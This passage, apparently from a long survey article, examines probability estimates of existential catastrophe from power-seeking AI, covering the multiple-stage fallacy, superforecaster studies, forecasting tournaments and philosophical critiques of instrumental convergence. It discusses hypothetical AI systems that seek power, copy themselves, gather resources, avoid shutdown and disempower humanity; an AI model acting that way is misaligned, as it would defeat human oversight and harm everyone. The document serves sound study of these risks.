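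## Whether multiplying the premises misleads

Garfinkel suspected that his own answer suffered from a problem Yudkowsky had already named the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Carlsmith discussed the objection in his report, but several of his reviewers thought he had still made the error.

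### Silver's six stages

The standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent.

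Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, faults Silver for misjudging what to expect once Trump had already passed four stages. It doesn't fault him for making a low forecast, since Trump surprised many people. If Silver's first four figures were right, replacing his last two with the market's single figure of 75 percent raises his forecast only to 4.7 percent.

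Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying the premises can mislead. First, people don't estimate each step's probability as if the earlier steps had already happened. Even those who know they should do this change their minds less over an imagined victory than they would over a real one. Second, people avoid extreme probabilities. Third, they ignore other routes to the outcome. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand.

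Avoiding extreme probabilities distorts the final estimate more as the number of steps grows. If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and someone splits it into ten steps, the steps must average about 98 percent each. A forecaster who has read about overconfidence and never goes above 90 percent will give the whole event at most 35 percent.

### A hidden common cause

A failure to condition does the most damage when one hidden fact affects every step. Suppose the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy". In a hard world each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 percent chance, and in an easy world each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who looks at any step alone will give it 50 percent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent. The true probability of all six is

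0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.266, or 26.6 percent.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster learns from each step. Once the first step has happened, the world is 90 percent likely to be hard, so the second step has an 82 percent chance. After two steps the world is almost certainly hard, and each remaining step has a chance of about 90 percent:

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.266.

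A forecaster who moves the probability of each later premise only halfway from 50 percent to the correct value still gets about 8 percent, less than a third of the right answer.

Arithmetic can't settle whether Carlsmith's premises share a cause like this. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that they probably do. The future usually surprises people, so if the first two stages that somebody predicted come about, the thinking behind the prediction was probably right about the later stages too. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested three possible common causes: a fast or concentrated takeoff, a civilisation that is bad at handling problems in general, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. He saw little connection in reality between how hard alignment is and when AI arrives, but someone who learns that Yudkowsky was right about one has a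 reason to trust him about the other.

In the same exchange, Carlsmith sketched a version of the argument that brings this last cause into the open. It asks how likely AGI is by 2070, and then how likely it is that MIRI's researchers are right about the danger. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2070 a 65 percent chance and gives MIRI a one in ten chance of being right that catastrophe would then be 90 percent likely. That possibility alone contributes 5.9 percentage points, more than the whole of Carlsmith's original estimate. (These figures are invented.)

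### Which side needs everything to go right

Soares also argued that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will tend towards 50 percent for each, which multiplies out to 1.6 percent over six steps and 12.5 percent over three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares worried that the figure came mostly from the method.

This is probably not the full explanation, because the other reviewers who multiplied credences in the same six premises got answers ranging from 0.00002 percent to 44 percent. The format therefore allows wide disagreement, but it may still lower each person's answer. Soares tested this on himself. His figures for the three-premise version had multiplied to 77 percent. He guessed that quick figures for all six premises would give less, and they gave 69 percent.

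Shortening the list does not address Soares's main objection, which is about which outcome requires many conditions. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so humanity survives if even one is false. Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

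Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that everything depends on whether survival really needs all three. People might get through with less than 20 years, for instance. If they are sure to survive when all three conditions hold, and have a 30 percent chance otherwise, their overall chance is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 0.46.

The same modest figures now give more than twice the chance of survival, so a conjunctive model of survival needs as much justification as a conjunctive model of catastrophe.

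Lifland's version of the objection drew an analogy to board games. Good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning, and he thought people should plan for AI in the same way. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down while safer AI systems watched for dangerous ones and researchers used the extra time to work on alignment. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask whether some particular system will take over. Lifland thought this made it easy to forget that there could be many developers, and that safety requires a state in which none of them deploys a system that would take over.

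Carlsmith accepted that his report could have stressed the need for such a state. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future was too broad, because it would bring in misuse, disasters unrelated to AI and merely mediocre futures. Lifland agreed to leave out disasters unrelated to AI but still wanted to know which states would be stable. Lifland's credences in the six premises multiply to 30 percent, and he put the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe at 35 to 40 percent, so routes outside the premises add 5 to 10 percentage points to his estimate.

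The gap is larger for Kokotajlo, whose credences multiply to 44 percent although he stated 65. On its form, Open Philanthropy asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. If he answered that question as written, other routes to catastrophe can't explain the gap, and his figures are inconsistent. For the product to reach 65 percent with his 77 percent for premise 1 unchanged, his other five credences would have to average about 97 percent instead of 89. If he meant to include other routes, catastrophe would need a probability of about 64 percent in worlds where APS systems are feasible but a later premise is false. The gap is easier to explain by his stated distrust of the method.

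### In defence of multiplying

Nobody in this dispute denies the chain rule. The fallacy lies in the inputs, or in treating an optional step as required.

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman that estimated the odds of success for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his figures were already conditional, as a footnote explained. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he conceded that it is hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen, and that his first version had included so many catch-all categories that they gave a 75 percent chance of failure for "other" reasons.

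Kaufman still thought the method was good. Companies use it to predict how many people will become customers, by estimating the share who will complete each step towards a purchase. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the total. But a company can watch thousands of people go through the steps and correct its estimates, and nobody can do that with Carlsmith's premises.

Carlsmith listed cautions that match the three parts of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. He treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound because it left out other routes to catastrophe, though in his replies to Soares he doubted that those made up anything close to half the risk. In favour of long arguments, he noted that an argument with few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another is better.

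Some claims do need many conditions, such as Carlsmith's example that a person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster should split that claim up and multiply the probabilities of its parts. Carlsmith told Soares that the skill lies in finding how many separate conditions a claim has and in making any common cause a separate premise. For the election, for instance, a forecaster could ask directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith thought his own argument needed at least three premises, because AI could arrive without alignment being hard, and alignment could be hard without everyone losing power.

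His three-premise version combines the incentives with the difficulty of alignment, and everything after that with the final catastrophe:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.046, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith's shorter version gives a slightly lower figure than the original 5.1 percent. It should have given a higher one if the number of premises had been lowering his estimate. But this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. Carlsmith himself doubted that the rewording did much to remove bias.

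Two further versions give the probability of survival instead of catastrophe. They are even less independent, since Carlsmith replaced each credence with its complement, so that 65 percent for feasible became 35 percent for not feasible. The result of about 95 percent for survival therefore follows from his original figures. Soares pointed out that these versions are also disjunctive, so modest figures raise the chance of survival, just as they lower the chance of catastrophe in the original. Carlsmith said he had mainly wanted to help readers who think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability.

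Disjunctive models have their own bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1 percent chance, the total risk is just under 10 percent. Someone who gives each route 5 percent, out of reluctance to go lower, will put the total at about 40 percent. Participants in a discussion reported in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism by making survival disjunctive, but they advised against simply switching to a model that leans the other way.

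### Distributions in place of single numbers

The objections so far suggest that Carlsmith's method gives too low a figure. The health economist Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, argued in his 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that most estimates were too high. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if AGI is developed.

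Bates surveyed 42 people with questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. He assumed that AGI would exist and excluded cases where someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic task. The average answers multiplied to 18.7 percent, while the average direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2 percent. He then borrowed a method from a paper on why people have found no sign of alien civilisations. For each question he picked one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times, treating each result as one possible world.

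The risk was below 3 percent in slightly more than half of these worlds and at least 50 percent in about 5 percent of them. The simple average was around 15 percent. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent because he used the geometric mean, which very low values pull down sharply. He concluded that the real risk was almost ten times lower than most experts believed.

To see where the low figure comes from, suppose a smaller example has six independent premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 20 or 80 percent.

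| Premises at 80 percent | Share of cases | Risk in each case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 23% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 2 or fewer | 34% | 0.1% or less |

The median and geometric mean of the risk are both 0.4 percent. The ordinary mean is four times as high, at 1.6 percent, because a few high-risk cases contribute most of it. It matches Bates's headline figure only by coincidence. One premise at 20 percent cuts the total to a fifth, and no later premise can raise it, so high and low values don't cancel out.

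Bates is right about this asymmetry, but it doesn't make catastrophe less likely. If a bag holds nine coins with tails on both sides and one with heads on both sides, most of the coins have no chance of landing heads, so the median chance is zero. But someone who draws a coin at random and tosses it has a 10 percent chance of heads, which is the mean. In the six-premise example, the mean equals what a forecaster gets by giving each premise 50 percent and multiplying, so using distributions doesn't change the overall probability.

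One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, who worked at the foundation behind the contest, asked whether any sense of probability would justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another replied that a geometric mean of odds is a good default, with exceptions, for combining forecasts from equally informed people. That may justify using one for the respondents' overall estimates. But Bates's worlds combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a misaligned system, and possibly nobody holds both views.

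This mixing also assumes that the premises are independent, an assumption Yudkowsky attacked. If the six premises in the example are equally likely to be all at 80 percent or all at 20 percent, the mean risk rises from 1.6 to 13 percent. Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle" when premises are correlated, and left fixing it to someone better at statistics.

His practical advice holds up better than his headline result. He wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, because the right policy for a 50 percent risk differs from the right policy for a 1 percent risk. In his results, the most useful thing to learn was whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts also differed most from the full group on this question. They put the chance that such a system would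 disempower nearly everyone at 76 percent, against 57 percent for the full group.

### False precision

Other critics objected to the numbers themselves. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) charged that mathematical estimates of the far future hide ignorance behind an appearance of rigour. They were criticising the general practice of calculating existential risks and did not examine Carlsmith's premises. They argued that the theory behind such calculations works best with frequencies observed over many trials, as with coin tosses, whereas probabilities about AGI are personal judgements. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers past events that forecasters might use as a guide, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and concludes that none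 of them reveals anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Carlsmith shared some of these doubts about his own figures. He answered that people act on guesses about the future whether or not they write them down, and that rough numbers are more informative to others than vague words, a point Open Philanthropy also made in its form. He warned that very exact premises can leave out scenarios that matter, and noted that each reader can still apply their own interpretation of a vague premise consistently.

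This is a good defence of stating a number to find out where people disagree, but a weaker defence of basing policy on that number. Quoting Carlsmith's 5 percent without its range of about 1 to 40 percent implies a precision he never claimed.

Loi and colleagues also suspected that numerical methods favour dangers with short, easily modelled chains of causes. They described a longer chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and people can't deal with existential threats. They admitted that only empirical research could show how common this bias is. If they are right, the problem is which scenarios people choose to model, and removing the numbers from Carlsmith's argument wouldn't fix it.

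### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

The dispute returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. He listed five things that might prevent it. Each figure in the middle column assumes everything above it has failed.

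| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He used the same arithmetic against the book's near-certainty. If each of five stages has a 90 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is only 59 percent. An overall chance of 95 percent requires about 99 percent at every stage. Soares had already accepted that conditional probabilities may need to be that extreme, so the arithmetic shows what the book's authors have to defend but doesn't refute them.

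Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate committed all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, saying that his figures were explicitly conditional and that his case differed from Silver's. He argued that a candidate who gets through several stages will probably get through the rest, but that everyone's death is far from guaranteed even if AI systems are misaligned and nobody has seen a warning. Harms granted that Bentham's Bulldog had avoided the most obvious mistakes but thought that calling the figures conditional was not enough.

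Harms also listed routes that the five stages leave out. One hostile system might defeat many friendly ones if attack is easier than defence, or people might lose power gradually through competition. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated the risk from other causes, such as misuse, at about 8 percent, so the 2.6 percent figure does not cover the total risk from AI. Harms objected to the first stage because its 10 percent includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. He thought it perverse to feel safer because people might stop when the debate was about whether they should.

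They also disagreed about how much weight to give other people's estimates. Harms noted that Bentham's Bulldog was far more optimistic than people he respected, including Lifland, who put the risk at about a third. A commenter on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, answered that the median in a large 2024 survey of AI experts was 5 percent, close to Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog had himself observed that a small chance of having badly underestimated the risk shifts the average more than a small chance of having overestimated it. If there is a 90 percent chance that the right figure is 1 percent, an 8 percent chance that it is zero and a 2 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the average is 1.5 percent. But he kept his estimate low because he took the "outside view" of each step and found many of them considerably uncertain.

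Harms thought this was the mistake. The "outside view" usually means judging a case by what happens in similar cases, without relying on its details. Harms imagined someone dividing the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because 99 percent sounds reasonable for a year like 2093. Multiplied together, those figures give a 63 percent chance of extinction. Here a modest-looking risk at each step leads to an exaggerated total, so the method can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

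Conditioning affects the 2.6 percent figure most at the two alignment stages. If ordinary training has failed, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods should look less promising. Suppose their chance of success falls from 70 to 40 percent. The total doubles to 5.2 percent. If the same failure is also evidence that developers are bad at noticing trouble, and the chance of a shutdown falls from 60 to 30 percent, the total reaches 9.1 percent. But systems that are hard to align might also misbehave more often while they are still weak, which would give people more near misses to act on and make a shutdown more likely.

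## What forecasters made of the premises, 2022 to 2024

Bentham's Bulldog and Harms disagreed about whose estimates deserve weight. Superforecasters, people whose forecasts have scored well for accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, are one obvious group to consult. In 2022 and 2023, a panel of them worked through Carlsmith's report and assigned a probability to each of his six premises.

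Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, ran the study. The Future Fund, which had also run the contest that Bates entered, started the project in 2022. The fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then collapsed, and Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract, in effect paying outsiders to check its own analyst's work.

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, each working alone, answered nearly the same questions as the invited reviewers in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. In May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

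| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
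| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their May figures imply a 42 percent chance that the first three are all true, twice his 21 percent. They also imply about a 10 percent chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 14 percent. They disagreed most about whether the damage would then grow until nearly everyone had permanently lost power, which Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance and the superforecasters 5 percent. If they had used his figures for premises 5 and 6 and kept their own for the other four, their product would have been 4 percent. Their overall figure of 1 percent therefore doesn't show how much of the argument they accepted.

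Premise 6 is an odd thing to ask forecasters about. It is partly empirical, since it depends on what the AI systems would do with their power, but Carlsmith regarded it as substantially a matter of ethics, and a good record of predicting elections doesn't qualify someone to judge what makes a future valuable. But the premise doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Replacing the superforecasters' 40 percent with Carlsmith's 95 percent raises the product of their premise estimates only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

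The medians also cover enormous disagreement. In the first round, answers on premise 4 ran from 0.001 percent to 100 percent.

### Why 0.2 percent and 1 percent can both be right

The May medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the superforecasters' overall estimate. If each person multiplies their own estimates, the median of the results need not equal the product of the medians, so this gap may not be the multiple-stage fallacy it resembles.

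Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. Ann gives them 60 and 20 percent, Ben gives them 20 and 60, and Cara gives them 20 and 20. The median for each premise is 20 percent, and multiplying the two medians gives 4 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's own two numbers gives 12, 12 and 4 percent. The median of those products is 12 percent, which is three times as high even though nobody has made a mistake.

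In September 2022, by contrast, the medians for the premises multiplied to 0.9 percent, three times the median overall estimate of 0.3 percent. A bias that always makes the product too low can't explain gaps in both directions.

Individual answers are better evidence. In the first round, 13 of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall figure close to the product of their own six credences. Most of them probably just multiplied, which would mean they made no separate overall estimate. But one forecaster gave an overall estimate of 5 percent with credences that multiply to 0.007 percent, and another gave 15 percent with credences that multiply to 0.4 percent. Yudkowsky's diagnosis predicts answers like these, although someone who included catastrophes outside the six premises would give them too. A third forecaster's overall estimate was 12 percent, lower than the product of 16 percent.

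On some simpler questions, the panel gave AGI a 40 percent chance of existing by 2070 and, if it did, a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Together these figures imply a 2.4 percent risk from worlds where AGI arrives by 2070, though they count catastrophes up to 2200, while Carlsmith's premises stop at 2070. Carlsmith noted that 40 percent for AGI is compatible with 80 percent for APS systems, because the definitions differ, but he wondered whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap.

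### The persuasion tournament

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accurate predictions, which doesn't work for questions about human extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a 2022 proposal published by the Future of Humanity Institute, called for a new kind of tournament. It argued that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

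The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and existential risk in general. They made forecasts and then discussed them in teams. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would predict.

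The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts.

Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The researchers also note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The contrast between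 near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, however, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities will expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary.

Some participants had a simpler explanation, which was that little real argument took place. One said that their subgroup had barely argued and that the forecasts had taken much less effort than journalists' accounts suggested. Another estimated that only a third of their group joined the discussion. Someone else remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and couldn't get superforecasters who suspected that AI was overhyped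 to look closely at why he disagreed. These complaints come from a handful of people who each saw only part of the tournament, but they make the lack of movement in the forecasts weaker evidence about the arguments themselves.

The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with, since about 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament's figures were not fully independent of Carlsmith's. The background material on AI gave seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent, and one participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. Outside the tournament, *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, by another forecasting group, used Carlsmith's definition of APS systems.

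Wording can greatly affect estimates of probabilities this small. When the organisers changed how they asked members of the public about extinction risk, the median estimate fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are this easily swayed.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's next study addressed most of the complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023 and focused on AI. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff.

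The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Sceptics could also question AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning about historical evidence, which concerned how often other species died out after humans arrived.

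"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than in Carlsmith's report. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world in which AI permanently ruled over billions of people would satisfy premise 5 but would not count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. The narrower definition doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When asked for the probability of AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave 1 percent and the concerned group gave 32 percent.

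#### Looking for cruxes

Participants tried to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the conclusion. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent. There is a 20 percent chance of some event that would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The average has to come back to where she started:

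0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such system.

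Arithmetic partly explains the small effect. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever moving above 1 percent, because that alone would put the average of their possible future estimates above 0.1 percent. Participants also gave no forecasts for several cruxes coming true together, and a run of alarming results might move sceptics much further than any single result.

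Most of the best cruxes for the concerned group were not the best for the sceptics. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of argument, would have changed few minds. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This suggests either that they trusted their peers to notice new evidence or that people tend to believe what their friends believe.

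#### Where the groups parted

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people within the next thousand years.

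This fits the Good Judgment results, where superforecasters readily accepted that people would build powerful AI but doubted that it would disempower everyone by 2070. If most of the danger lies centuries away, a sceptic who accepts much of the argument will still give a tiny estimate of the risk by 2070 or 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the concerned group's list of its best arguments began with the point that survival requires many things to go right, which Soares had already made against Carlsmith. The sceptics left this point out of their summary of the concerned group's case, and began their own list with the opposite point, that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The sceptics either hadn't fully taken in the other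 view or didn't think it worth listing, though this may have been the most important difference in how the two sides set up the problem.

### How much to defer

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after the Good Judgment study. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, and he was unsure how far the superforecasters' record applied to questions about 2070. In an earlier comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question had been open for only 214 days.

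He accepted that he had to move a little. If higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less so. Suppose he had put the risk at 10 percent, thought it 75 percent likely that the superforecasters would come in below him, and would have gone up to 13 percent otherwise. Then he should go down to 9 percent when they do, since 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10. The more confidently he expected low numbers, the less they should move him. (These figures are invented, and he hadn't written down a prediction in advance.)

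His first reason is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledged, much of the skill in forecasting may lie in how much weight to give each consideration, and a written review can't fully convey that. A superforecaster could offer familiar arguments and still judge them better.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration made a stronger case for deferring to the superforecasters. If a long argument about the future fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of prediction, the commenter wrote, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough, since such arguments are usually wrong. The commenter added that people in AI safety have more at stake, because their work may be among the most important in history if they are right, while a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. Another commenter had suggested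 that the worried side needs long arguments only because it is predicting a break with history. The first agreed but didn't think this was a reason to trust the arguments more.

This case relies on the superforecasters' record, and by mid-2025 some of their forecasts about AI could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored 38 of the tournament's questions, including four on AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

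| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the four underestimates are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy barely correlated with how high they rated the long-term risks.

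The record therefore gives little reason to prefer either side's long-term estimates. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the group's median made the forecasts considerably more accurate, which counts in favour of Good Judgment's aggregate. But even the tournament's medians did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

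The mistake about AI progress also has little direct effect on the superforecasters' answer to Carlsmith, because it mainly concerns premise 1. They had already given that premise 80 percent, and raising it to 100 would lift their product only from about 0.21 to 0.26 percent. The mistake matters more if AI that arrives early leaves people less time to solve alignment or organise a defence, because the probabilities for premises 3, 4 and 5 would then need to rise as well. A benchmark score can't show whether people would stop a system that was already causing a trillion dollars of damage.

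More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9 percent.

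## The power-seeking premise under philosophical scrutiny, 2021 to 2026

Reviewers and forecasters have estimated the probability of Carlsmith's premises, but those estimates don't establish whether the reasoning behind the premises is sound. Philosophers have examined instrumental convergence more closely than any other part of that reasoning. Two of the six premises rely on it. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to do great damage (premise 4) because power helps with most goals. He also expects alignment to be difficult (premise 3), partly because useful goals that power would not help with are hard to find.

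### Three claims under one name

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that certain means would improve an agent's chances for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad argues that this sentence contains two separate claims, and that the case for catastrophe needs a third:

1. Usefulness: power would raise the chance of achieving many different goals.
2. Pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
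3. Catastrophic pursuit: they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he does pursue it. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because people would fail and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

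An AI won't necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to its goal, because pursuing something has drawbacks. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or invent new technology first, since that would delay the milk. Even if an AI does seek power, the result need not be catastrophic. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

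Thorstad notes that several defenders of the argument define instrumental convergence as usefulness alone. He cites the philosopher Leonard Dung's 2024 argument that AI will disempower humanity, the review by Bales and colleagues, and an essay by Ngo and Adam Bales. These defenders therefore need further reasons to reach the third claim.

That claim is slightly stronger than Carlsmith's premise 4, however. It concerns "a wide range" of intelligent agents, while premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power harmfully. A few dangerous systems among many harmless ones could make premise 4 true, but they would have to overcome the harmless ones to make premise 5 true.

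### What "most reward functions" means

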